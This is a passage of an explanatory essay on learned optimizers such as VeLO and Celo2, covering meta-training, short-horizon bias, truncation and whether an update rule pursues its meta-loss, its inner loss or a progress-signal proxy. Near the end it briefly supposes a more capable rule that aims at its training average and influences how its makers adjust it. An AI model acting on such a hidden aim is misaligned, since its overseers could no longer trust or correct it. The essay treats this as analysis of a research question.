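# Which objective a learned optimizer pursues, if it pursues any

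## How a learned optimizer is trained and then used

A learned optimizer is a small neural network that trains other neural networks. Its makers develop its formula through many practice runs rather than writing it by hand. They score the runs and adjust the optimizer so that later runs score better. Then they freeze it, and users apply it to their own networks and data. The best-known example is VeLO (Versatile Learned Optimizer), which a team at Google published in 2022.

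At least three quantities could be taken for the objective of such a system: the score it was trained on, the error of the network it is currently training, and the signs of progress it uses as input, such as the recent trend of that error. These usually rise and fall together, so people who work with learned optimizers rarely need to distinguish them. The optimizer may also pursue none of them.

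### From a fixed formula to a trained function

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Each task comes with a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are poor and low when they are good. In the study of learned optimizers this is the *inner loss*, to keep it apart from the score of the optimizer itself. Training changes the weights step by step so that the inner loss falls. The simplest method is gradient descent:

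φ(t+1) = φ(t) − α · g(t)

φ(t) stands for the weights at step t. The gradient g(t) is, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and the minus sign moves the weight the other way. The learning rate α scales the step. For example, a network with a single weight and the loss φ² has gradient 2φ. Starting from φ = 1 with α = 0.1, the weight goes to 0.8, then 0.64, and on towards zero, where the loss is lowest. With α = 1.1 it goes to −1.2, then 1.44, and the loss grows without limit. Much of the work of training networks goes into choosing α and designing schedules that change it over time.

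Most practitioners use a more elaborate optimizer. Adam, which is hand-designed, keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so that each weight's step size suits the scale of its own gradients. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) calls the variant AdamW the standard optimizer for the main training phase of language models.

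All of these are instances of one scheme, which Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, write as

φ(t+1) = φ(t) − U(g(t), …; θ)

The *update rule* U turns gradients and other readings into a change in φ, the weights of the network being trained. In gradient descent, U multiplies the gradient by α, and θ is the single number α. In a learned optimizer, U is itself a neural network, and θ is the set of that network's weights, called the *meta-parameters*.

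In code, the difference between Adam and a learned optimizer looks small. The documentation for PyLO, a software library of ready-made learned optimizers, compares the two in *Background*. Both keep the same sort of running averages. Adam then applies its fixed division, while the learned optimizer passes the averages, the current weight and the step count to a small network, which returns a direction and a magnitude. Both then subtract the result from the weight. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, trace the automatic search for update rules back to the 1990s; the version with a trained neural network in place of U dates from 2016.

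### The two loops

A *run* is one complete training of one network, starting from random weights. At each step, the program feeds the network a batch of data, computes the inner loss and its gradient, passes both to U, and subtracts what U returns from the weights. The run ends after N steps, where N is the *horizon*. The inner loss at the last step is the *final loss*. θ does not change during the run.

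*Meta-training* is a second loop around the first, and this is where θ changes:

1. The program draws a task from the *task distribution*, a collection of practice tasks with their frequencies. A task consists of a dataset, a network design, an inner loss and a way of setting the initial weights.
2. It carries out a run on that task with the current θ.
3. It computes a score for the run, the *meta-loss*.
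4. It estimates which small shift of θ would have lowered the meta-loss, and makes that shift.
5. It returns to the first step with another task.

Over many rounds, this process searches for the θ with the lowest average meta-loss over the task distribution. The designers choose how to define the meta-loss. In *µLO*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026) average the inner loss over the whole run, while Metz and colleagues use the final loss.

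Meta-training takes a lot of compute because a single score can require a complete run. Many projects reduce this compute through *truncation*, which means computing the signal for θ from a short segment of a run. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) adjusts θ after every 50 steps of practice runs that last between 100 and 2,000 steps. *VeLO* does not use truncation and trains every practice network to completion.

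After this training, θ is frozen, and someone uses U to train a new network on a new dataset with a new inner loss. *Enhancing Fractional Gradient Descent with Learned Optimizers* (2025) also describes the optimizer's parameters as fixed during use, with only the current solution changing. A frozen rule can still respond to what happens during a run, because its running averages, and in some designs an internal memory, carry information from step to step. The same θ can therefore produce large updates early in a run and small ones late. This memory starts afresh with the next run, and no one computes a meta-loss during use or changes the rule in response to what happens.

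In an October 2026 experiment described in *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent watches a run and rewrites the optimizer's source code while the run is under way. The optimizer's rule therefore changes in response to the task, unlike the rule in a learned optimizer such as VeLO.

### VeLO's design and training

VeLO's update rule has two levels. The weights of a network come in arrays, or tensors, such as the matrix of connections between two layers. For each tensor, VeLO runs a copy of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next, with 512 hidden units. The LSTM outputs a step-size factor for its tensor and coefficients that combine stored sets of weights into the weights of a second, tiny network with two hidden layers of four units each. This tiny network computes the update for each weight in the tensor. A model may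 have hundreds of millions of weights but only some hundreds of tensors, so running a large network per tensor adds little computation, while a network that runs once per weight must be very small. The LSTM copies also share a signal, so the updates to one layer can depend on the state of the others.

Metz and colleagues list all of the rule's inputs. It receives averages of past gradients over three time spans, averages of their squares, and the mean and variance of the weights in each tensor. It also receives the training loss, smoothed over ten time spans and converted into features that are near −1 when the loss is falling, near 0 when it is flat and near 1 when it is diverging. These features are a *progress signal*, meaning an input that indicates during a run whether training is going well. The last input is the fraction of the run completed. VeLO can compute this fraction only if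 the user supplies the length of the run at the start. That number is called the *step prompt*.

Within a run, U receives gradients, weights, the loss so far and a clock. It does not receive the meta-loss, since for a single practice run VeLO's meta-loss is the final loss, which does not exist until the run is over. Meta-training lowers the meta-loss across many runs on many tasks, adjusting θ between runs. Near the end of a run, the training loss that VeLO receives is almost the same number as the final loss used to score the run. But VeLO receives it only as the network's current loss, just as it does at step 10, when the loss contributes nothing to the score.

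Metz and colleagues used evolution strategies to find better meta-parameters. This method adds a random shift to θ in one version and subtracts the same shift in another, carries out runs with both, and compares their meta-losses. Averaging many such shifts, each weighted by the difference in meta-loss it produced, gives an estimate of the direction in which the meta-loss falls. The alternative is to differentiate through every step of a run, but this tends to become unstable when runs are long, because a tiny change in θ can completely change the course of a run of thousands of steps.

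The practice tasks covered image classification, image generation, language modelling and the training of other small learned optimizers, with randomly drawn network sizes and designs. The program also deliberately distorted some tasks, for instance by delaying the gradients or lowering the numerical precision. Horizons ran from 200 to 20,000 steps, and up to 200,000 in the last phase, which the team added after noticing poor results on long runs. The process used between 1,000 and 4,000 chips for about four weeks, or some 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's machine-learning chip). The team ran it only once and changed settings by hand along the way, and the paper describes the procedure as "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated".

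### How VeLO's claims have fared

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks similar to the practice tasks, and compared it with Adam at its best learning rate for each. Adam needed more steps on every task to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000. It needed over four times as many on about half of the tasks, and over sixteen times as many on 14%. With a single run per task, VeLO also beat a more flexible relative of Adam on more than 85% of the tasks, even though that optimizer's settings were tuned with 1,000 trials. Metz and colleagues also report that VeLO fell behind on models above roughly 500 million parameters and on runs of about 200,000 steps or more, and that it did poorly in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer.

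Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO independently and got less favorable results. They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers on four larger workloads from a public benchmark, all at default settings. VeLO had the lowest training loss on one workload, predicting molecular properties. On image classification, its training loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for the best rival, though it did well on data not used in training. They found that VeLO was not faster in general and that the step prompt, the one setting it leaves to the user, needs to be chosen carefully.

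The two sets of results conflict less than their summaries suggest. Metz and colleagues showed large gains on small tasks similar to those the optimizer was trained on, while Rezk and colleagues showed that the gains do not carry over reliably to larger and less familiar tasks. Four workloads are a weak basis for a general conclusion about speed, but they are enough to show that the optimizer can't be assumed to work well on every task.

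Later work has mostly tried to get the same results with less compute. *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) presented Celo, which took 24 GPU-hours to meta-train. By the paper's aggregate measure, Celo outperformed VeLO and 15 tuned hand-designed optimizers on unfamiliar tasks. But a year later, three of the same researchers wrote in the paper on its successor, Celo2, that Celo fails on large tasks and that VeLO had remained the strongest learned optimizer at scale. Celo2 needed 4.5 GPU-hours and stays stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, where VeLO does not. It is more stable partly because it learns only the form of the update, which means the user again has to choose the step size. Thérien and colleagues instead rescaled the updates according to the width of the network, which let optimizers with practice runs of 1,000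 steps cope with runs 25 times as long.

In July 2026, *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) still described learned optimizers as often unable to compete with hand-designed ones. The paper's training method restarts practice runs from late, difficult stages and has the learned optimizer begin by imitating an established one. Celo2 trained this way beat both AdamW and Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer, on language models of 30 and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) presents the learned optimizer that has taken the least compute to train so far, a rule with 37,389 meta-parameters trained in 0.87 GPU-hours. It improved on Adam on a range of small models, but Adam ran at default settings, and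 in the main language tests the learned optimizer's own runs used Adam for the input and output layers.

Developers of the largest models have so far kept using hand-designed update rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 as models that adopted Muon, one such rule. As of late 2026, research on learned optimizers continues, with good results at small and medium scale. VeLO still has by far the broadest training of any learned optimizer.

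### Three candidates, and what "pursue" could mean

A running club keeps only the coaches whose runners have good race times on average. One of these coaches takes on a new runner. The coach could now be aiming for a good place in the club's table of averages, a fast race for this runner, or a high fitness score on the runner's sports watch, which the coach checks after every session. For most of the season, all three goals call for the same training. In the last week before a race, however, rest improves the race time but lowers the watch's score, so a coach aiming for a high score orders another hard session. A coach aiming for a good place in the table gives the most hours to whichever runner can improve the average most, who may not be the new runner.

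The counterparts in VeLO are these:

| Candidate | For the coach | For VeLO | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-loss | The club's table of average race times | Final loss over many practice runs | Only in meta-training, after a run |
| Inner loss | This runner's time | Training loss of the network in hand | At every step of a run |
| Progress signal | The score on the watch | Features that show whether the loss is falling | At every step of a run |

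A coach who follows the watch for its own sake has adopted a *proxy*, a quantity that correlated with the intended one in training but can stop correlating with it in other conditions.

The coach was picked by the table, but this doesn't show that the coach aims at the table, because selection by a score works whether or not the one selected cares about the score. A coach who has never heard of the table can stay in the club for decades by wanting each runner to do well, or out of habit, if the habits are good. Similarly, evolution strategies shift θ in directions that lead runs to end at a lower loss, whatever goes on inside the rule. Suppose one rule contained some representation of the meta-loss and used it to choose updates, and another only multiplied gradients by well-chosen numbers. If their runs ended equally well, meta-training would not select one over the other. Meta-training selected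 VeLO by its meta-loss, but the claim that VeLO aims at the meta-loss is about how it works or would behave, and needs separate evidence.

The list of inputs alone also doesn't rule out that VeLO aims at the meta-loss, because an agent can aim at something it does not observe. People save for retirement, for example, before they have experienced it. To do this, a system needs some internal representation of what it aims at, and the list does not show whether a rule of VeLO's size has one.

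A learned optimizer may not pursue any objective. Gradient descent reliably lowers a loss, but nothing in its update rule, φ − αg, corresponds to an aim, and a more complicated rule doesn't have an aim just because it is more complicated. Even if VeLO pursues nothing in the full sense, the question of which objective it pursues can still mean three things.

One way to infer a learned update rule's objective is to find the one that best explains its updates. For each candidate objective, we work out what updates the rule would make if it were pursuing that objective, then compare them with its actual updates. This distinguishes between candidates only in situations where they predict different updates. The method makes no claim about the rule's inner workings. It may also fail to identify an objective, if no single candidate predicts the updates better than a plain description of the formula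 does.

One can also ask which aim meta-training gave the optimizer as its function. Philosophers of biology use the term *proper function* for the effect for which a thing or its ancestors were selected. A heart's proper function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise. Because proper function depends on history, a diseased heart that pumps badly still has pumping as its function. By the same reasoning, an optimizer that ruins a run on an unfamiliar task keeps whatever function meta-training gave it.

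The remaining option is to ask which goal a more capable update rule would have if it came from the same kind of meta-training and had enough memory and computation to represent goals and plan for them. VeLO's behaviour gives only indirect evidence on this, because several goals could have led to equally good practice runs, and a small rule may be unable to represent any of them.

The answers can differ, even for one optimizer. If tests showed that VeLO's updates favor a falling loss trend even when this makes the final loss worse, that trend would be the aim that best explains its updates. Its function could still be a low final loss, because that is what its practice runs were scored on. A larger rule with the same training might detect the conflict between the two and favor either one.

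## The meta-loss: the score that selected the update rule

A meta-loss turns a complete run into a single number. Write ℓ(t) for the inner loss after step t and N for the horizon. Work on learned optimizers mostly uses one of these scores:

- average loss: (1/N) · [ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(N)]
- final loss: ℓ(N)
- final validation loss: ℓᵥ(N)

The subscript v marks validation data, which the run does not train on. Meta-training lowers the chosen number, averaged over everything that differs between runs, which for VeLO means the task, the initial weights, the order of the data and the horizon.

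The average loss weights every step equally, so a rule scores well by lowering the loss early and keeping it low, whereas the final loss depends only on where the run ends. Most projects use the average. *Celo* (2025), for instance, scored runs of 100 to 2,000 steps by their mean training loss. Thérien and colleagues also use the average, but note that the final loss, the final accuracy or any other measure could replace it.

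Metz and colleagues chose the final loss as VeLO's meta-loss because in their trials it led to lower losses than the average loss did. They accepted that the loss may stall or even rise in the middle of a run. The final loss is a training loss, which the program measures on extra batches after the last step. Moudgil and colleagues mistakenly describe VeLO in one passage as optimized for the lowest final validation loss.

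Whether optimizers are scored by training loss or validation loss matters in practice. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) meta-trained optimizers of one design on one set of tasks, small image classifiers with runs of 10,000 steps. They scored some optimizers by training loss and others by validation loss, averaged over the run. Those scored by training loss lowered the training loss faster than tuned hand-designed optimizers, but did poorly on test data. Those scored by validation loss reached a lower test loss. During a run, all of the optimizers received gradients, weights, running averages and the step count, but no validation data or loss values. A score can therefore shape an optimizer's updates even if the optimizer never receives the quantity being scored.

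### One loss, three learning rates

An example small enough to compute by hand shows how much depends on the score. Take a network with two weights, x and y, and the inner loss ½(x² + 0.1y²), which is ten times more sharply curved along x than along y. The run starts at x = 1, y = 1. The update rule is gradient descent, and its only meta-parameter is the learning rate α. The gradient is (x, 0.1y), so each step multiplies x by 1 − α and y by 1 − 0.1α. After N steps the loss is

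ℓ(N) = ½ · [(1 − α)^(2N) + 0.1 · (1 − 0.1α)^(2N)]

Meta-training now amounts to choosing α, and the best choice depends on the score:

| Score to minimize | Best α | Loss after 1 step | Average loss over 100 steps | Loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after 1 step | 1.01 | 0.040 | 0.0021 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Average loss over 100 steps | 1.17 | 0.053 | 0.0019 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Loss after 100 steps | 1.80 | 0.354 | 0.0099 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

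With α = 1.01, a single step almost eliminates x, but y shrinks by only about 10% per step. With α = 1.80, each step moves x past zero, first to −0.80 and then to 0.64, so the loss after one step is almost nine times as high as with α = 1.01. But y shrinks by 18% per step, so by step 100 the loss is about a hundred million times lower.

The average loss over 100 steps has the same horizon as the final loss, but its best α is much closer to the one-step value because the losses late in the run are too small to affect the average much. With α = 1.17, the first five steps contribute nearly three quarters of the total.

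Neither of the rules φ − 1.01g and φ − 1.80g contains a horizon, and each uses the same formula at step 99 as at step 1. The horizon affected which learning rate meta-training selected, but examining a frozen rule without its history does not show which meta-loss selected it. For example, on the one-weight loss ½ · (5/9) · x², a learning rate of 1.80 reaches the minimum in exactly one step, so a one-step score on that task would select the same rule as the 100-step score in the table.

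Unlike these rules, VeLO can adapt its updates to the run length the user specifies, but it does not receive the range of run lengths on which meta-training scored it. That range affected VeLO through the values of its meta-parameters, just as the horizon affected α.

### Short-horizon bias

Scoring an optimizer on full-length training runs takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use shorter runs and hope that the result holds for full-length ones. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that it often doesn't. Scoring on short runs favors learning rates that are too small, which they called *short-horizon bias*.

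Wu and colleagues' main example is a quadratic loss with 1,000 weights and very unequal curvatures. At each step the optimizer receives the gradient of a slightly wrong version of this loss, with its minimum shifted at random, which imitates the noise of training on small batches. They compared three ways of setting the learning rate and the momentum (the share of the last update that carries over into the next). A greedy schedule used the values that gave the lowest expected loss immediately after each step. An optimized schedule was chosen to give the lowest expected loss at step 250. The third method used a single tuned pair of values for the whole run. The optimized schedule ended at a loss of 4.25, the fixed values at 42.19 and the greedy schedule at 63.86.

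The greedy schedule did worst because it cut the learning rate early, which left the remaining steps too small to make progress along the flat directions. It cut the rate early because noise makes the weights jump back and forth along sharply curved directions, and a lower learning rate immediately reduces this jumping and therefore the loss. The optimized schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, while the loss along the sharply curved directions hardly fell, and then lowered the rate.

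Wu and colleagues also found that the bias disappears in this setting if there is no noise, or if all directions have the same curvature and noise. The two-weight example above has no noise, but the horizon still matters because every step uses the same α. If the learning rate could change, a step with α = 1 would remove x and a second step with α = 10 would remove y, bringing the loss to zero. A greedy choice of learning rate and momentum does equally well in two steps. Short horizons can thus mislead in at least two ways, through noise or because the rule cannot act differently at different steps.

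The same team repeated the comparison on a real network, a classifier of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 units. They tuned the initial learning rate and an exponent that controls how fast it decays, for horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The best exponents for the shortest and longest horizons differed by a factor of more than a hundred. When run for 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned for 100 steps was ahead early in the run but ended with a training loss more than a thousand times higher than the schedule tuned for 20,000. The gap in classification errors was smaller, though the network trained on the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained.

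These experiments concern learning rates and momentum, not full learned optimizers. Wu and colleagues argue that the bias should carry over because a learned algorithm can implicitly contain a learning-rate schedule. That seems right, but it does not establish how large the effect would be for a rule with many thousands of meta-parameters.

Short-horizon bias can also affect methods that adjust an optimizer's settings during training. Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021), in *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, change settings such as the learning rate every few steps, in the direction that would lower the validation loss. They acknowledge that such locally greedy changes risk this bias, but still report practical gains. Unlike VeLO, their method uses a score, the validation loss, to adjust the optimizer during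 the run.

### Truncation

Truncation can introduce a similar error even when the whole run is as long as a real one. Each segment starts from the weights the previous segment reached and yields its own meta-gradient, the direction of change in θ that raises the score. This meta-gradient treats those starting weights as fixed, so it leaves out how a change in θ would have made them better or worse.

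In 2019, Metz and colleagues measured the error for a single meta-parameter, Adam's learning rate. The task was training a small two-layer network on handwritten digits for 10,000 steps. They started the learning rate at 0.001, already close to the best value, and let meta-training adjust it using segments of various lengths. With short segments, meta-training lowered the learning rate and made the score worse. With segments of 1,000 steps, or with the whole run as one segment, it raised the learning rate and improved the score. Meta-gradients from early in the run pointed strongly towards a higher learning rate, and later ones pointed weakly towards a lower one. With short segments, their sum was anti-correlated with the true meta-gradient, so it tended to point the wrong way.

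They also saw the problem in a full learned optimizer. Meta-training with fixed segments of 10 or 100 steps converged poorly, and segments of 1,000 steps gave results that varied widely between random starts. Their preferred method gradually lengthened the segments from 50 steps to 10,000.

Many recent projects avoid the error with Persistent Evolution Strategies (PES). This variant of evolution strategies draws a fresh random shift of θ in each segment, but multiplies the resulting difference in loss by the sum of all shifts since the run began. The estimate can therefore capture how a shift in the first segment affects the loss thirty segments later. Huang and colleagues describe the estimate as unbiased, and both they and Moudgil and colleagues use PES with segments of 50 steps. Truncation therefore doesn't by itself mean that an optimizer learned to reduce the loss only over the next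 50 steps.

But PES does not lengthen the runs. Half of Celo2's practice runs are shorter than about 450 steps, because the program samples run lengths so that each doubling of length is equally likely. Runs that always start from random weights also use much of the compute on early steps that the optimizer already handles well, so Huang and colleagues start some runs from the point where an earlier run's loss was lowest, just before it levelled off or diverged.

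Truncation did not affect VeLO, but short horizons still could. Until the last phase of meta-training, about half of its practice runs had fewer than 2,000 steps, because the program sampled their lengths with the same bias toward short runs. Metz and colleagues took an optimizer from before that last phase, which had practiced on runs of at most 20,000 steps, and tested it on runs of up to 100,000. It did well on some tasks, but on others the loss became unstable or stopped falling steadily.

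They found two ways to fix this. One was to continue meta-training with longer runs, as in the last phase. The other was to leave the optimizer unchanged but apply it only once every ten steps, to the gradients collected in between, so that even the longest run needed at most 10,000 updates. The same optimizer then worked better, which suggests that the problem was the number of updates, which had exceeded anything in meta-training, rather than the tasks.

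### Why the meta-loss and the inner loss need not compete

For an update rule with unlimited capacity, minimizing the meta-loss does not conflict with minimizing the inner loss on the user's single task, even though the meta-loss averages over many tasks.

Let h stand for everything that the rule has received in a run up to some step: the gradients, weights, losses and clock readings. The average final loss over all runs is a weighted sum over the possible histories at that step,

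M = Σ P(h) · E[ℓ(N) | h]

where P(h) is the probability of reaching history h, and E[ℓ(N) | h] is the final loss to be expected after it. The update that the rule makes after h has no effect on P(h), because h has already happened. Nor does it affect the terms for other histories at the same step. If the rule can respond to every history separately, it makes the whole sum as small as possible by making each term as small as possible. The best update after h is therefore

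U*(h) = the update u that minimizes E[ℓ(N) | h, u],

assuming the best possible updates from then on. One can work these out backwards from the last step. P(h) multiplies its term by a positive number, and this doesn't change which update is best.

The formula still includes the other tasks, since the expectation runs over all tasks that could have produced h, each weighted by its probability given h. But they now matter only as candidates for what the present task might be, and the readings rule out more of them as the run goes on.

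Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, prove a result of this kind for prediction. Suppose a program repeatedly draws a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and trains a network with memory to predict its tosses. The network with the lowest score, averaged over all coins, adjusts its predictions to the present coin. After h heads in t tosses, it predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(t + 2), which is 80% after seven heads in eight tosses, even though the average coin is fair. A small recurrent network that Ortega and colleagues trained on ten-toss sequences developed memory states that closely resembled a table of head and toss counts.

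*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the claim on several prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like the mathematically ideal ones and had a similar computational structure. Training neural networks is a much larger problem than these tasks, so the case for applying the claim to update rules relies on the argument above rather than on direct tests.

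Ortega and colleagues' result also requires that the network be able to express the ideal strategy, that training find it, and that the memory be large enough to hold everything relevant about the past. On inputs that never occurred in training, including longer sequences, the network's behaviour depends on how it happens to generalize.

Even under ideal conditions, the ideal rule minimizes the *final* loss of the present run, so it allows a higher loss now if that leads to a lower one at step N. The argument therefore does not equate the meta-loss with the inner loss at each moment. The rule's updates also depend on how often each kind of task appeared in practice. If two kinds of task look the same at the start of a run, the rule will favor updates that suit the more common kind, or the kind where a bad update raises the final loss more.

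The comparison with the running coach therefore also needs correcting. The coach can choose between this runner and the club's average, but VeLO has no such choice during a run because nothing it does to this network can improve the training of another.

### When one setting has to serve several tasks

Real update rules have limited capacity, so tasks compete during meta-training. For example, gradient descent with a single α might be meta-trained on two equally common practice tasks. Each task has one weight, x, which starts at 1. The loss is ½x² for the first task and 0.05x² for the second, and the score is the loss after one step.

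The best α is 1 for the first task alone and 10 for the second alone, and each brings its own task's loss to exactly zero. When the tasks share one α, the average score is lowest at α ≈ 1.01, almost exactly the best value for the first task. The second task's loss then falls only from 0.05 to 0.040. Moving α to 10 would bring that loss to zero but raise the first task's loss from 0.5 to 40.5. The first task has more influence on the average because its losses are on a larger scale.

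A user who applies this frozen rule to the loss 0.05x² gets slow training. The rule multiplies the gradient by 1.01, a compromise between the two tasks that was fixed during meta-training, before the run began. During the run, it applies this multiplier regardless of the other task, so it is not slowing training on this task to benefit the other.

Capacity here depends on which functions the rule can express, and the number of meta-parameters is a poor guide to it. The rule U(g) = β · g/|g|, which moves a distance β against the sign of the gradient, also has only one meta-parameter. With β = 1 it solves both tasks in one step, because both weights start at a distance of 1 from the minimum. The tasks conflicted earlier because of the form of gradient descent, and they don't conflict under this rule.

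VeLO lies somewhere between the single α and the rule with unlimited capacity. It can respond to the task it is given. For example, when Metz and colleagues used it to train language models with widths from 32 to 512 units, it took smaller steps on the larger models without being told to. But a rule of fixed size cannot have a separate ideal response for every history that the practice tasks could produce, so some compromises must remain in its meta-parameters. Those compromises depended on how the team weighted the tasks, and VeLO's weighting is unusually hard to state.

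### Why VeLO has no single meta-loss

The formula in the VeLO paper is simple: the meta-loss is the final training loss. The actual procedure departed from it in several ways.

Losses from different tasks are on different scales, as in the example with the shared α, so a plain average would let the tasks with large losses dominate. To prevent this, Metz and colleagues scaled each task's meta-gradient to length one before averaging. They point out that only the relative frequencies of the tasks then matter, not the size of their losses, but admit that they no longer have "a well-defined meta-objective".

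In the shared-α example, the meta-gradient of the first task is α − 1 and that of the second is 0.001 · (α − 10). Without scaling, they cancel at α ≈ 1.01. Scaling leaves only their signs, which are +1 and −1 everywhere between 1 and 10, so they cancel throughout that interval. α would stop wherever it entered the interval or drift with the noise. If the first task makes up 51% of the draws instead of half, α goes to 1, and it goes to 10 if the share is 49%.

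In this example, meta-training still lowers a score, but it is |α − 1| + |α − 10|, the sum of the distances to the two best values, rather than the average loss. With several meta-parameters, there is generally no such score. A pair of functions (A, B) of two meta-parameters a and b can be the gradient of some score only if the derivative of A with respect to b equals the derivative of B with respect to a. Take a single task with the meta-loss ½(a² + 4b²). Its gradient is (a, 4b), and scaling it to length one divides both parts by r = √(a² + 16b²). The two derivatives are then −16ab/r³ and −4ab/r³, which differ wherever a and b are both non-zero.

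Scaling the gradient does no harm for a single task, since the scaled gradient still points in the direction in which that task's meta-loss rises. But when meta-training adds up the scaled gradients of many tasks, the sum is generally not the gradient of any function. One could follow these directions around a closed loop in the space of meta-parameters and return to the start having gone downhill on balance. No quantity that depends only on θ can behave like that, so the process can't be described as lowering any such quantity.

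Metz and colleagues mention that when the meta-loss is random, scaling the meta-gradient can even produce steps that do not lower the loss at all. Suppose that the measured meta-gradient of a task is −1 in nine cases out of ten and +20 in the tenth. Its mean is +1.1, but scaling each measurement to length one before averaging changes the mean to −0.8. The sign changes because scaling gives rare but severe failures, which dominate an ordinary average, no more weight than any other case.

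The VeLO team wrote formulas by hand to bring the losses of each family of tasks into a common range, but meta-training on these gave worse results. They also trained a network to predict how well standard optimizers would do on a given task, so that they could measure VeLO's loss against the prediction. They thought this was closer to the right long-term solution, but it was complicated and did not perform better. They ultimately used the handwritten formulas only to monitor progress, and a caption in the paper reads "there is no single meta-loss to plot".

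Scaled meta-gradients give a lot of weight to how often a task came up, and the program favored tasks that needed little computing time. It first drew an upper limit on the computing time per step and then chose a task that stayed below it. The lowest limit, 20 microseconds, has a stated probability of 0.65, though the probabilities in the paper add up to 1.1. Only image tasks were eligible under this limit, and language models were eligible only at limits of 100 microseconds and above. The program also discarded meta-gradients that arrived too late, which affected slow tasks more.

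Evolution strategies also changed the score, because they estimate the gradient of a smoothed meta-loss, the average of M(θ + σε) over random shifts σε, where σ sets their typical size. The smoothing is necessary because the exact meta-loss can be extremely jagged. Metz and colleagues illustrated this in 2019 with a one-weight loss that has two valleys. At low momentum the run settles in the nearer valley, at higher momentum it reaches the deeper one, and at still higher momentum it swings between them before settling. In long runs, the final loss jumps at the momentum values where the outcome changes.

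Smoothing favors rules that still do well when their parameters change slightly. In the two-weight example, the best α for the loss after 100 steps was 1.80. Raising α to 1.90 makes that loss about a billion times higher. If the score is instead the mean over two runs, one with α raised by 0.1 and one with α lowered by 0.1, the best value falls to 1.72.

Finally, the team changed the procedure by hand while it ran. Metz and colleagues divide meta-training into four phases:

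| Phase | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smallest tasks, for about 17 days | Starting point |
| 2 | Medium-sized tasks, smaller batches | Signs that VeLO was overfitting to its practice tasks |
| 3 | Return to an earlier version, batches twice as large | Runs on the evaluation tasks had begun to diverge |
| 4 | Larger tasks, longest runs extended from 20,000 to 200,000 steps | Poor results on long runs |

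Each phase started from meta-parameters produced earlier, so VeLO carries the effects of all the phases. People also helped select the update rule, using a standard that was not in any formula in the procedure. In phase 3, the team returned to an earlier version and discarded one line of development because of results on evaluation tasks, which were not part of the meta-loss. To guide such decisions, they often looked at the tenth percentile of performance on these tasks, because they valued decent results on every task above very fast training on a few.

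Like VeLO, the optimizer of Huang and colleagues was meta-trained on a changing score. Its meta-loss is (1 − a) · I + a · ℓ, where ℓ is the inner loss and I measures how far the optimizer's updates differ in direction and size from those of an established optimizer. The weight a rises from 0 to 1 during meta-training, so the score changes throughout, but it has an explicit formula at each stage.

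### What "pursuing the meta-loss" could still mean

The claim that VeLO pursues its meta-loss cannot refer to one exact function of θ, because the meta-training procedure had no such function. The claim could still mean, more loosely, that VeLO aims at a low final training loss on tasks like its practice tasks. Within a run, this means aiming at a low final loss for the current network, along with two things that the inner loss alone does not supply.

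An optimizer that aimed for a low loss at step N would let the loss rise at step N/2 if that helped. VeLO's late drop in loss, towards the end of the run length it was given, fits this aim. An optimizer that aimed for a low average loss would give up less earlier progress for a lower final loss, as happens with α = 1.17 compared with α = 1.80.

The other is a set of expectations about what the task is likely to be. On an unfamiliar task, the optimizer would make the updates that suit practice tasks that produce similar readings, even when those updates are bad for the current task. A poor result of this kind would not show that the optimizer was pursuing something other than the current task's loss, because a mistaken guess about the task or a compromise left over from meta-training would explain it equally well.

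A much stronger claim is that VeLO aims at the average itself and would give up some of the present network's performance to improve the average. No experiment within a single run could distinguish this aim from one confined to the present network, because VeLO's updates don't affect any other run. The two aims would call for different updates only if the rule could influence something beyond its own run, such as which tasks it receives next or how its makers adjust θ. A rule could use that influence only if it represented such effects.

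## The inner loss: the quantity the optimizer is given to reduce

Most users of a learned optimizer would say that it is trying to lower their network's loss. Three observations partly support this view, and all three are largely true of VeLO. The update rule receives the gradient of the current task's loss. Its updates change if the user replaces that loss with another, even though the meta-parameters stay the same. It also lowers losses that were not used in meta-training. But these observations support weaker conclusions than they seem to, and they don't establish when the loss should be low or on what data.

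### Receiving a gradient

A rule can receive a gradient without using it to reduce the loss. The rule φ + αg has the same input as gradient descent, φ − αg, but raises the loss at every small step. So the list of inputs shows only that the rule receives information about the current loss.

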